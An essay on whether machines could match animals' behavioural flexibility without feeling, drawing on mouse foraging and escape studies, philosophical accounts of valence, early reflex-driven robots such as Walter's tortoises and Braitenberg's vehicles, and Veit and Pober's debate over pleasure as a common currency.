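# Whether Animal-Level Flexible Behaviour Can Be Engineered Without Affect

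## What is being asked: animal skills, evaluation and feeling

Animals learn where to find food, drop habits that no longer bring rewards, and take risks when hungry that they would refuse when full. Several research programmes are trying to build machines that can adjust their behaviour in the same ways, which involves them in an old dispute about feeling. The neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp, Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms, along with Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who write on the origins of consciousness, link this flexibility in animals to affect, meaning pleasant or unpleasant experience. Others hold that an internal signal ranking some outcomes above others could produce the same behaviour whether or not anyone feels it. If they are right, an engineer could in principle build a machine that is as adaptable as a mouse but has no feelings.

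A mouse experiment illustrates the behaviour in question. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling in the tail of striatum*, trained mice to leave a shelter and cross an arena to a spout that dispensed drops of a high-calorie drink. They later added a mock predator, the "monster", which charged with a burst of noise and movement whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, but could not reach the animal. The eight well-fed mice almost stopped collecting drops, while the nine hungry mice kept collecting, and with less delay. The groups differed in how long they stayed in the open on each trip only after the monster was added.

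Even this small problem requires several skills. The mouse has to remember where the drink and the shelter are, recognise a danger it has never met, register how much energy it has left, and choose between two actions it can't do at the same time.

The same team traced part of the mechanism, using an unfamiliar object in place of the monster. Fasting activates "hunger neurons" in the hypothalamus, which reduce the release of dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain where dopamine seems to signal possible threats. When the researchers switched on the hunger neurons in well-fed mice, the mice ate more and spent longer investigating the object. When they triggered dopamine release in hungry mice, the mice avoided the object more but afterwards ate as much as other hungry mice. We can explain much of a hungry animal's boldness this way without referring to feelings of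 hunger or fear. The mice may still have had such feelings, since a feeling might simply be what some of this activity amounts to.

### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2023) contains the best-known proposal for building machines with an animal's skills. NeuroAI is research that uses findings about brains to design AI systems, and AI systems to study brains. The paper's central idea is the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an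 artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

Zador and colleagues think animals share a set of abilities despite these specialities. Animals act on their surroundings with a purpose, behave flexibly, and use little energy (a human brain runs on about 20 watts). Their most basic skill is moving towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. They also combine smell with sight, use the result to tell food from danger, find their way back to earlier places, weigh possible rewards against possible threats, and handle objects precisely. Zador and colleagues note that even worms have most of these skills to some extent. They propose a series of tests in rough evolutionary order, from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, with recordings of real animals as the standard at each step.

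Feeling is not on the list. The proposal mentions consciousness only in a remark that people are easily tricked into imputing it to language models, and it quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called the old sensorimotor knowledge of animals "usually unconscious". It doesn't deny that feeling plays a role, however, and the list does include "weighing rewards and threats", which someone like Panksepp would say animals do by feeling. The proposal doesn't need to settle the matter, because machines would pass or fail on their behaviour. Turing chose conversation partly to avoid asking whether a machine could think, and a dam-building test for an artificial beaver would likewise leave open whether it feels anything.

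Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of a similar mechanism. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay on bodies in NeuroAI, describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Its flexible body and the swirling water produce all of this movement, so a network trained to swim might control swimming quite differently from a fish's brain.

In 2022 the paper reported that no machine built a nest, foraged for berries or cared for young, and that no system was close to passing the test. The virtual animals have improved since. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an anatomically detailed fly that walks and flies in a physics simulator. The Transmitter reports similar full-body models of rats and mice, most of them still little more than skeletons.

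### Tests of flexibility that a machine could sit

"Indistinguishable from a mouse" is a distant and vague target. Comparative psychologists have narrower tests for the part of it that matters most here, behavioural flexibility, though they disagree on what the term covers. In *Behavioral flexibility*, Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020) counted 1,867 publications that used it up to the end of 2018. Some authors use it for all learning, some only for the ability to unlearn, and others for skill at getting food that is hard to reach. A workable definition is that a flexible animal adjusts its behaviour to new situations, changed needs and changed consequences, and is not limited to a fixed set of responses, and four tests cover most of this.

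The most widely used test of behavioural flexibility is reversal learning. An animal learns that one of two options, say the left-hand cup, holds food. Once it chooses reliably, the experimenter moves the food to the other cup and counts how many attempts the animal needs to switch. *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* defines flexibility in similar terms, as changing preferences when circumstances change, on the basis of learning. Some researchers prefer a harder version with many reversals in a row, where the animal can learn that the rule keeps changing and so switch faster each time.

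Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal is acting for an outcome or out of habit. The animal learns to press a lever for a certain food, and the experimenter then makes that food less attractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. If it now presses less, even before pressing has brought it any of the devalued food, it must have been acting with the outcome in view. If it presses as much as before, it was acting out of habit.

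Escape can be tested in a similar way. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, put mice in a round arena with twenty holes, only one of which led to a shelter, and projected a growing dark spot overhead, which mice treat as a threat without any training. The mice ran straight for the shelter, even when that meant running towards the spot. They could remember where it was after a single visit of as little as 18 seconds. When the researchers moved the shelter to the opposite side and let the mice discover it, four out of nine fled to the new place the next time the spot appeared, and all nine did so reliably after the spot had appeared about four times. The mice mostly froze when the shelter was closed and ran again when it was reopened. Vale and colleagues describe closing the shelter as devaluing the outcome of flight. The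 experiment rules out the idea that escape is a fixed reaction to a dark spot, though it isn't quite the classic devaluation test, because the mice presumably wanted safety as much as ever and only the means of getting it had changed.

Another test is a conflict between needs, such as food against safety, which the mice faced when they met the monster. The fourth is a new problem that no practised action will solve, typically a puzzle box with food inside. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain size in passerines* divides this kind of invention into holding back the habitual response, trying new actions, and learning which cues go with the solution.

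An animal that fails one of these tests may still have the ability. Lea and colleagues describe a study in which 27 of 28 oystercatchers each used only one technique to open mussels, although the species has three. Sticking to what works is often sensible, so Lea and colleagues separate what an animal knows from what it does. In their model, each possible response has a strength, which represents the animal's knowledge, and a formula turns strengths into the probability of acting. Flexibility is one adjustable number in that formula, and changing it in simulations reproduced some of the effects that other researchers had attributed to flexibility.

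Researchers can already give many of these tests to machines. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual laboratory where a program steers a small creature around a fenced arena with ramps, tunnels, buttons and movable boxes. Its 900 tasks are modelled on animal experiments and cover spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use.

### Evaluation without a claim about feeling

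To pass any of the four tests, a creature or program must rank states or actions as better or worse. "Evaluation" here means any internal signal that does this, whether or not anyone experiences it. "Affect" is narrower and means a good or bad state that somebody feels.

The difference between evaluation and feeling is clearest in software. In the Animal-AI arena, valence is the plus or minus sign of a number added to an agent's score. The score starts at zero and drops by a small fixed amount with every step. It rises when the agent touches what Voudouris and colleagues call a "positively valenced" object, which stands in for food, and falls when the agent touches a "negatively valenced" one, which stands in for an electric shock.

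With real animals the line is easier to lose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice exposed to visual threats*, showed a looming dark disc to mice on their way to a reward. Over 3,862 trials the mice fled at once in 11.8% of cases, paused and then fled in 43.2%, froze in 5.8% and carried on in 39.2%. The researchers modelled the choice as a running total of evidence for escape, *x*, which changes from moment to moment according to

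d*x* = (−α*x* + β*s*(*t*) − *r*) d*t* + δ d*W*

The size of the disc, *s*(*t*), pushes the total up, and β sets how strongly. The leak α brings it back towards zero, *r* pulls it down, and the final term adds random noise. When *x* crosses a threshold, the mouse runs. This is a very simple form of evaluation, in which one number determines whether the mouse stays or flees, and the equation has no term for how the mouse feels. Yet Li and colleagues also write of the animals' "fear level", which they judge by how fast a mouse runs, how soon it hides and how long it takes to come out again. Used that way, "fear" names a pattern of behaviour, and running speed can't show whether the mice also experience fear.

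### Three accounts of valence

Much of the confusion concerns the word "valence", which means the positive or negative character of a state. Philosophers disagree about what that character is, and on some accounts unfelt valence is a contradiction in terms.

On one view, valence is an intrinsic property of how an experience feels, so that grief and toothache, though different, would share a common badness. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who rejects this view, describes it in *Valence and Value* (2018) and credits versions of it to Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts in *Pleasure and Desire*. If the view is right, valence is conscious by definition and cannot exist without experience.

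Carruthers himself thinks that valence represents value, meaning how good or bad something is for the organism. The representation is rough and graded and needs no concepts, much as one can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting. According to *On Valence* (2023), an animal or person imagining the available options usually chooses the one with the best overall valence. When an apple tastes better than expected, the difference raises the stored value of apples. Valence also steers attention, and from this Carruthers argues that it need not be conscious. For example, someone proofreading a dull article reads the word "island" and suddenly starts daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the memory became active unconsciously and its positive valence drew it into awareness, so the valence must have been present before the person was aware of the memory.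 He also gives the example of the reward signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to structures deep in the brain.

A defender of the felt-quality view can reply that the signal in these examples is evaluative but unconscious, and need not be called pleasure. That seems fair, but the defender then concedes that some evaluation happens without feeling.

The remaining account treats valence as a command. *More of me! Less of me! Reflexive imperativism about affective phenomenal character* (Barlassina and Khan Hayward, 2019) argues that an experience is pleasant because it carries a command to get more of that same experience, and unpleasant because it carries a command to get less. Barlassina's *Valence* gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps down milk to get rid of the sensation, despite knowing that their mouth is undamaged. Carruthers objects that people stare at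 gruesome accidents, although a command to get less of the experience ought to make them look away. He also objects that the brain's valence signals occur in different networks from the ones that issue motor commands.

Barlassina's notion of valence, which he sets out to explain, is also conscious by definition, because he defines valence as an experience's feeling good or bad. But he accepts that hunger can include a command to find food without feeling pleasant or unpleasant, so a command as such could occur without consciousness.

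The choice between these accounts affects what we can conclude about quite simple animals. Carruthers writes that valence is thought to be common to all organisms capable of evaluative learning, including pond snails. On his definition, "flexible learning requires valence" may well be true, but it leaves open whether a snail feels anything. On Barlassina's definition, the same claim implies that the snail feels pleasure and pain. Someone could easily mix the two definitions without noticing and argue that flexible choice needs valence, valence is pleasantness, and so flexible choice needs feeling. The two premises are both plausible only if "valence" changes meaning between them.

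### What "flexibility requires affect" could mean

The slogan itself hides at least three claims, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave the others afloat.

Someone might mean that flexibility and affect are the same thing, as water and H₂O are. Any clear case of one without the other would refute this identity claim. Barlassina describes a person who has been miserable for months, has tried everything, and has stopped trying. The person is still miserable, but the misery no longer changes what they do. A defender could say instead that affect is identical with the evaluation behind flexible behaviour. Evaluation that nobody feels would refute that version. Defining affect as whatever does the evaluating would make the claim true but uninformative, because a program with a running score would then have affect, and we still wouldn't know whether it experiences anything.

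The claim that matters most to engineers is that no mechanism, living or built, could produce animal-level flexibility without affect. A single machine that passed the tests and felt nothing would refute it. But someone who accepts the claim can conclude that any machine that passes must feel something, so a refutation needs a reason other than the behaviour itself to think feeling is absent. People can report what they are aware of, which is why cases of humans who learn or choose without awareness matter so much in this debate. For a machine, knowing the whole program helps only if we also have a theory of what feeling depends on. The claim could also be true of some abilities and false of others. If reversal learning needs no affect but outcome devaluation does, a machine that manages only reversal learning would not refute the claim about outcome devaluation. The failures of earlier machines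 do little to support the claim, since those machines lacked many things besides feeling.

The claim may instead be historical, that evolution on Earth happened to produce flexibility and affect together. Only animals could provide evidence against that, for example a lineage that passes the tests and gives good independent grounds for thinking it has no affect. A robot couldn't, just as an aeroplane couldn't show that birds fly without feathers. The impossibility claim implies that every flexible animal has affect, but even if every flexible animal does have affect, flexibility without it could still be possible. In reply to the familiar remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, Zador and colleagues say that anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and settle on a branch would do well to study birds closely. Similarly, the historical claim would give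 engineers a good reason to study the circuits behind affect in animals, but it wouldn't show that they have to copy the feeling too.

It would also leave unexplained why affect evolved. Barlassina and Khan Hayward asked why representations, desires and "affectless commands like the urge to defecate" would not have been enough. A year later, Barlassina wrote that the question still puzzled him.

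## What robots driven by reflexes can and cannot do

The simplest alternative to a felt command is a reflex, a direct link from sensing to movement. A pure reflex responds only to what the sensors detect at that moment. It stores no record of which places or actions turned out well, so it has nothing like the running score in the Animal-AI arena. Since the late 1940s, researchers have built robots that run almost entirely on reflexes, and onlookers have credited them with hunger, fear and even free will.

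### Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built his first two robots, Elmer and Elsie, partly to test whether a few richly connected parts could produce complex behaviour. Each was a three-wheeled machine under a shell. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists the working parts as "two receptors, two nerve cells, two effectors". The receptors were a photocell and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell, the nerve cells were vacuum tubes, and the effectors were a driving motor and a steering motor.

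Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, uses Walter's unpublished notes to explain how the robot tortoises worked. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the photocell together while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped across the floor. Moderate light stopped the steering motor and ran the driving motor at full speed, so the tortoise headed roughly towards the lamp. Whenever it drifted so far that the photocell lost the light, the steering restarted and brought it back closer to its course. Very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. A knock on the shell turned the amplifier into an oscillator that switched the motors between two settings about once a second. The tortoise then alternately pushed and turned until it was clear of the obstacle, and light had no effect until then.

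The tortoises needed no separate part for hunger. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, so a lamp that had repelled a freshly charged tortoise now attracted it. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch, and only a tortoise low on power would go all the way in. The hungry mice that put up with the monster behaved rather similarly. But Holland found no record that the whole recharging cycle ever worked, and Walter expected most tortoises, left to themselves, to "perish by the wayside".

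Long-exposure photographs of Walter's robot tortoises carrying candles show the paths they took. A tortoise that started midway between two equal lights went to one and later to the other, because its turning photocell always caught one light first. The commentary that seems to belong to this photograph calls the result "free-will". In front of a mirror, a tortoise's headlamp went off when the photocell caught the lamp's reflection. With the reflection gone, the lamp came on again. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal flicker and jig like this would be justified in attributing self-recognition to it. Holland doubts that the surviving mirror photograph shows this behaviour. The candle was much brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit, and the path looks more like that of a tortoise repeatedly approaching a reflected light and bumping into the glass.

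The press went further. The newspaper report *This Toy Tortoise Begs and Sulks* said the tortoise purred at silk stockings and sulked for days after too many instructions, and TIME's *Paradise Lost* called Elmer and Elsie "happy beasties".

### Fear and attack from two wires

*Vehicles* (1984), a book by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is a thought experiment about the same temptation, using 14 kinds of imaginary machine. One of the simplest has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each sensor controls one motor.

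Suppose the wheels are 10 cm apart and each rolls at a speed, in centimetres per second, equal to the reading of the sensor that drives it. A lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 6 on the left sensor and 4 on the right. If *v*L and *v*R are the left and right wheel speeds, the vehicle moves forward at (*v*L + *v*R)/2 centimetres per second and turns at (*v*R − *v*L)/10 radians per second, with positive values meaning a turn to the left.

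With uncrossed wires, the left wheel runs at 6 and the right at 4. The vehicle moves at 5 cm per second and turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. As the lamp falls behind, the readings drop, perhaps to 2 and 1, and the vehicle slows to 1.5 cm per second. Because it moves quickly away from light and slowly in the dark, Braitenberg called it the "coward", according to Sarah Lawrence College's course notes.

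With crossed wires, the left wheel runs at 4 and the right at 6, so the vehicle turns left at the same rate, towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, both sensors read about 5 and it drives straight ahead. Light weakens with the square of distance, so halfway there the readings and the vehicle's speed are both about 20. It is going faster still when it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this vehicle "aggressive".

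The two machines differ only in where two wires end. If the lamp is exactly in front, both readings are equal, so the coward drives into it too.

Suppose instead that light slows the wheels, so that each runs at 10 minus its sensor's reading. The uncrossed vehicle now turns towards the lamp and stops facing it, while the crossed one slows near the lamp but turns away and leaves. In a review of the book, Shalizi describes such machines as showing love, and "affection combined with a wandering eye". Braitenberg concluded that inventing a mechanism that behaves in a certain way is easier than working out the mechanism by watching the behaviour.

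### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, found a way to combine many such links in a working robot. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a machine with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its bottom layer treats every object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of distance. The program adds up these forces and moves the robot in the resulting direction, and a separate reflex stops it if something is directly ahead. The next layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds. A third looks for a distant open space and steers towards it.

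A higher layer takes control by suppression, replacing the usual input to a lower module with its own signal for a set time. The rest of the lower layer keeps running, so the robot could head for the far end of a room and still swerve around people on the way.

The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything. With only the bottom layer running, it backed away from anyone who approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. Brooks wrote that it would find a large empty space and sit there "contented" until something moved towards it.

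A later robot, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. According to *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), the modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. One module lined the robot up with a can, others started the arm when the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The hand would close just as readily on a can that somebody held out to it, so the robot was not following a plan, although it looked as if it was. Brooks also describes a program that followed moving objects, including a pink plastic flamingo, although nothing in the program represented an object.

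### Webb's cricket

Walter and Brooks built machines that resembled animals in general, whereas Barbara Webb's robot copies how a female cricket finds a mate, closely enough for Webb to give it the same tests as crickets. The female walks or flies towards a male's song. She has to recognise the song of her own species, locate the singer, and choose one male if several are singing.

Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a small wheeled robot with two microphones and four simulated neurons. On each side, an auditory neuron excites a motor neuron, which turns the robot to that side. The auditory neuron also weakens the matching connection on the other side. It fires sooner when the sound is louder, so the robot usually turns toward the song. The connections weaken under rapid firing and need a gap to recover, and a motor neuron needs several bursts before it fires.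 The robot therefore turns only when the song has the right rhythm, because a continuous sound leaves the connections too weak to fire a motor neuron, and the bursts of a slow song are too far apart to add up.

Webb and her colleagues played the robot a tone that repeated at nine different intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals between 26 and 58 milliseconds, and most closely between 34 and 50, much as crickets do. When two speakers played the same song, it went to one of them, and if one was louder, it went to that one. When a song came from directly overhead and a steady sound came from one side, it turned away from the steady sound. Crickets do this too, and biologists had taken it as a sign that crickets filter the song separately on each side and then compare the results, but the robot did it without filtering or comparing in this way.

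Webb and Harrison concede that one could deny this is "true" recognition, but they ask what evidence there is that the cricket does anything more. They claim only that the evidence so far requires nothing more complicated, not that crickets work like the robot. A cricket has around 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot, though it also uses them for much else.

### Conflicts, worthless rewards and surprises

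Webb and Harrison added a visual reflex to a robot that already turned towards a song. Many insects correct their course when the whole scene seems to rotate, and a chip gave the robot the same response. The two reflexes conflicted, because every turn towards the song made the scene seem to rotate, and the visual reflex turned the robot back. Webb and Harrison solved this by letting the sound reflex switch off the visual one during a turn. They then made the left motor run 20% faster than the right. The robot reached the speaker in only five of ten trials without the visual reflex, but with it, the robot tracked the song about as well as it had before the fault.

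A fixed priority was enough there because a turn towards the song should always override the correction. The choice between food and safety that the mice faced with the monster is harder, because the right order depends on how hungry the animal is and how great the danger is. A robot mouse that always put fleeing above feeding would starve in front of a predator that couldn't reach it, and one that always put feeding first would eventually eat in front of a predator that could. A designer could add a switch that reverses the order when energy runs low, but the right switching point depends on the size of the threat, the distance to shelter and the amount of food. If energy and these three quantities each have three levels, the designer has to provide for 81 situations, and a fifth quantity raises that to 243. The University of Auckland's *Subsumption Architecture*, a set of lecture notes,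 attributes much of the difficulty of programming robots for ambitious tasks to this growth in combinations.

Brooks's robot could already do more than follow a ranking, because one module combined the direction towards a goal with the directions away from obstacles. This works for steering, where the sum of two directions is another direction, but a mouse can't go halfway between eating and hiding. The directions can also cancel out. When a sonar error placed the goal beyond a wall, they nearly did, and the robot stood still. Another module then freed it by starting a new search, as it did whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds. Without that module, which Brooks had included in case the robot got stuck, it would have stayed there.

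The tortoises accidentally came close to being tested with a reward that had lost its value. The lamp set fire to the original hutch, and Walter's replacement had a lamp but never a charger. Judging by the wiring, a tortoise with a low battery would still have entered the new hutch every time, because nothing in it connected the lamp with getting charged.

A designer can make a reflex depend on need, as Walter did with his fading amplifiers. To pass an outcome devaluation test, an animal must also have learned which lever brings which food. A designer can't wire in that knowledge beforehand without knowing how the experimenter will pair levers with foods.

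Surprises also cause trouble for robots driven by reflexes. On her way to a candle behind a polished fire-screen, the robot Elsie spent some time chasing the reflection of a candle she carried on her back, though she eventually reached the one behind the screen. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) explains that reflexes are enough only when the creature can perceive the cues it needs from where it is, and no step that looks right now leads to disaster later. A jigsaw meets both conditions, since a piece either fits or it doesn't, and placing one correctly never spoils another. Making tea for guests doesn't, because someone has to work out beforehand how many cups to bring and how to fit them on the tray. The escape of the mice in Vale and colleagues' arena doesn't either, because they ran to a shelter they remembered.

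### Would more reflexes be enough?

These robots weaken the case for inferring feeling from approach and escape. If two wires can make a vehicle speed away from a lamp, speeding away is not in itself evidence of fear. This assumes that the vehicle feels nothing, which most people will accept, though someone who thinks all matter has some feeling would not. A fleeing mouse may still feel something, even if a vehicle can flee without feeling. The robots also don't show that flexible behaviour is possible without feeling, because they mostly lack that flexibility. People who think flexibility depends on affect can accept everything about the tortoises and reply that animals use affect when their reflexes are not enough.

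A robot with enough reflexes might behave flexibly. The best evidence for this is Anil Seth's *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection*, which describes a simulated animal that has only direct links between sensors and motors, all active at once. A genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful designs over many generations, shaped the links. The animal showed the full range of behaviour that researchers usually explain by a mechanism for choosing actions, although it had no such mechanism.

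Other results suggest that adding links is not enough unless they are well organised. In 1990 Brooks still listed getting more than about a dozen modules to cooperate as an unsolved problem. In *Computational mechanisms for action selection*, Tyrrell (1993) starts from a zebra that must keep choosing between grazing and its other needs. Tyrrell used a detailed simulated world to test several theories of how animals choose, and found shortcomings in them. Bryson used the same world in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, and a system with its reactions arranged in a hierarchy did better than fully parallel ones. That system was still reactive, so her result suggests that a well-ordered stack of reflexes can work fairly well even when many goals conflict.

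Pure reflexes can't produce reversal learning, in which an animal has to switch cups after the experimenter moves the food, unless the animal can see or smell the food. Without those cues, the two cups look the same before and after the move. A pure reflex gives the same response to the same input, so no number of them can produce a switch that depends on where the food went. A robot with one bit of memory could switch by following the rule "go back to the same cup if it held food, otherwise try the other one", and Brooks's modules can store that much. If one of the two cups always holds food, the robot needs only one mistake to switch.

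But suppose the better cup holds food on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. A robot following the rule leaves the better cup every time it finds it empty. In the long run it chooses that cup 80% of the time, and further trials don't improve its choices. A robot that kept a running tally for each cup could do better, but a tally is a stored value, so the robot would no longer be working by reflex alone. Braitenberg's later vehicles also learn. Adding enough to the stack may well produce behaviour as flexible as an animal's, but part of what has to be added is evaluation, and we can't learn from robots that lack evaluation whether it has to be felt.

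## Weighing food against danger on one scale

A robot that keeps a tally for each of two cups only has to compare food with food. Animals face harder comparisons because they have several needs and can't meet them all at once. A vole can't sleep in its burrow while it forages, and the field with the most seeds may also be the coldest or have the most owls. Meeting one need leaves the vole worse off on another, so its behaviour has to trade food off against warmth and safety.

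An animal could compare its needs by giving every option a value on a single scale, which biologists who write about these choices call a common currency. Ten needs would then require ten conversions. Comparing each pair of needs separately would require 45 exchange rates (food for warmth, warmth for safety and so on), and the rates might not agree. An animal that preferred food to warmth, warmth to safety and safety to food could keep switching among them without settling. A single scale prevents such cycles. It also helps with the growth in combinations that troubles designers of reflex robots. For five quantities with three levels each, a designer needs 15 values, one for each level, instead of 243 separate rules, provided that the effects simply add up.

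### Cabanac's rats in the cold

In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that the currency is pleasure. Physiologists studied eating, drinking and temperature control, but had no way to compare the strength of these drives when they conflicted. Cabanac, drawing on a 1975 paper by McFarland and Sibly, points out that the animal still has to rank them. He theorised that it ranks them by pleasure and displeasure, and picks whatever brings the most pleasure overall.

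Rats with free access to food tend to eat more of a low-energy food to make up for the missing energy. An earlier experiment, *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire* (Swiergiel and Cabanac, 1988), tested whether they would still do so in a conflict of this kind, when eating meant going into extreme cold. Seven rats learned to eat during the same two hours each day, and then to take that meal in a chamber at −15 °C. Each rat had a heated home at one end of a 16-metre zigzag maze, with the food at the other end. The rats had three foods for ten days each, in varying order: ordinary chow, a food containing cellulose with 30% less energy, and a food containing added fat with 30% more.

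The rats ate the same mass of food whatever its energy content, and lost weight on the poor food. They would have had to eat about 43% more of it to get their usual energy. Most of the shortfall came from the first three to five days, when they ate little of the poor food.

Swiergiel and Cabanac measured the amount eaten, body weight, and the length and speed of meals. From the meals they inferred that palatability, or how good the food tasted, determined how much a rat ate, and they thought it likely that richer food tastes better. Concluding that the rats felt pleasure takes a further inference from palatability. Even the first inference is shaky, because if taste set the amount and fat tastes best, the rats should have eaten more of the fatty food than of the others. Instead they ate the same mass of all three foods, as they would have if they had stopped after a certain bulk of food.

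A more general problem is that Cabanac measures pleasure in animals by what they choose. Whatever the rat chooses counts as the more pleasant option, so the theory cannot fail for animals. In people, he measures pleasure by their ratings, which are a better test because people could have chosen options they rated as less pleasant. But even a perfect match between ratings and choices would leave open whether the pleasure caused the choice or one unfelt evaluation caused both.

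Rats' facial reactions to tastes are another sign of pleasure. *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that cooling the hypothalamus made rats eat and warming it did not, but neither changed their facial reactions to pleasant or unpleasant tastes, even in the rats that ate during cooling. A rat can apparently become readier to eat without the food tasting any better. Cabanac could answer that eating brought some other pleasure, such as relief, that doesn't show in the face, but he would then need a way to detect that pleasure other than by the eating.

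### Veit's Cambrian argument

The philosopher Walter Veit uses Cabanac's idea to explain why feeling evolved. *Précis of A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (Veit, 2025) distinguishes two currencies. The ultimate currency is fitness, roughly an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, which determines which trade-offs natural selection favours. But an animal can't know how a dash across open ground will affect its number of descendants. It needs a proximate currency that is available at the moment of choice and roughly tracks fitness, and Veit argues that pleasure and pain provide it.

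Veit places this development in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, when animals acquired new ways to move. The number of possible movements grows quickly with the number of limbs. An animal with six legs, each of which can swing forward, swing back or stay still, has 729 combinations available at any moment, and one with eight legs has 6,561. Most of these are useless, so the animal needs a fast way to discard them and compare the few that remain. *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, Pober's critical reply to Veit, describes one of the cases Veit relies on. Some creatures before the Cambrian could move a little, but their line lost the ability before it gave rise to today's sponges. Veit explains the loss by proposing that they had bodies that could move but no evaluating system to make movement worthwhile.

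According to Veit, the first feelings were bare attraction and aversion, and conscious sights, smells and self-awareness came later. He calls a creature that feels only attraction and aversion "Benthamite", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who held that pleasure and pain govern what we do. Veit traces consciousness to the Cambrian, as do other writers for different reasons.

The argument rests on two claims: that mobile animals needed a common currency, and that felt valence became that currency. The first is plausible, though hard to test on animals that left only fossils. Most of the dispute is about the second claim.

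### An agent that adds up scores

Imagine a simulated rat in a warm nest. It can stay there, visit a near patch of food or visit a far one. Its program gives each option a score

*S* = *hF* − *C* − 3*R*

where *F* is the food in grams, *C* is the time in the cold in minutes and *R* is the risk of attack in per cent. The value of a gram of food, *h*, depends on hunger. It is 2 when the agent is hungry and 0.5 when it is nearly full. The agent takes the option with the highest score.

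| Option | Food | Cold | Risk | Score when hungry | Score when nearly full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 g | 0 min | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Near patch | 6 g | 2 min | 3% | 1 | −8 |
| Far patch | 10 g | 8 min | 1% | 9 | −6 |

The hungry agent goes to the far patch, and the nearly full one stays at home until it is hungry enough that a gram of food is worth more than 1.1. If a hawk settles by the far patch and raises the risk there to 5%, the hungry agent's score for that trip drops to −3, and it goes to the near patch instead. The agent trades food against cold and danger, and its choice changes when its needs or surroundings change.

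*Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) treats an emotion as a loose bundle of five components: feeling, thinking, action, expression and bodily change. Each can have its own job, as when a racing heart supplies the muscles with oxygen for running away, and they can work partly independently. We can therefore ask which of these jobs need the feeling.

Suppose the far patch also felt attractive to the agent, with a strength of 9. If the feeling only accompanied the score, the agent would behave as before. If the feeling changed what the agent did, for example by making it more cautious after a fright, a programmer could get the same caution by raising the 3 in front of *R* after every attack. This assumes that the effects of feeling are regular enough to write down. It might also be that, in the right kind of system, the feeling is the score, so there would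 be no separate feeling to add.

Veit could object that the example understates the difficulty, because a programmer has already put food, cold and danger into the same units, whereas an animal gets very different signals from its gut, skin and eyes. He also argues that an animal needs to know how much better one option is than another, not just which is better, and that feeling was probably easier for evolution to reach than the alternatives. He accepts that evolution could have managed without feeling, but suggests that a robot as good at these trade-offs as an animal might need something akin to it. However, the agent's scores also show how much better one option is than another, and nothing in them has to be felt. Converting the signals is a real problem, but it has to happen before there is a total to feel, and Veit thinks that most of this work is unconscious.

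### Pober's reply

Pober grants that Cambrian animals needed a common currency for weighing food against danger, and that feeling could have been one. But he objects that this argument supports any system that could provide such a currency, and he describes two that could do so without feeling.

One is what Pober calls unconscious affect, a state that does everything a feeling does but isn't felt. He cites experiments in which faces flashed too briefly to be noticed changed how much people drank but not how they said they felt. Pober argues that if the unfelt version has the same effects, it should have evolved first, because the conscious version is more complex and uses more resources. Animals with the unfelt version would then have outcompeted the others. This is the weaker half of his case, because he doesn't show that feeling uses extra resources. If feeling is a certain kind of evaluation,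 as Veit believes, there may be no version that does exactly the same thing with fewer resources.

His other candidate is the reward system, which learns how good things are by comparing the reward it expected with the reward it received. It stores a value for each kind of thing between encounters, which a feeling can't do because it exists only while it is felt. An animal that relied on feeling alone could keep those values only by feeling all of them all the time. Pober sees no reason why, without stored values, the same food in the same circumstances should get the same score today as yesterday, and a currency that fluctuates like that would be of little use.

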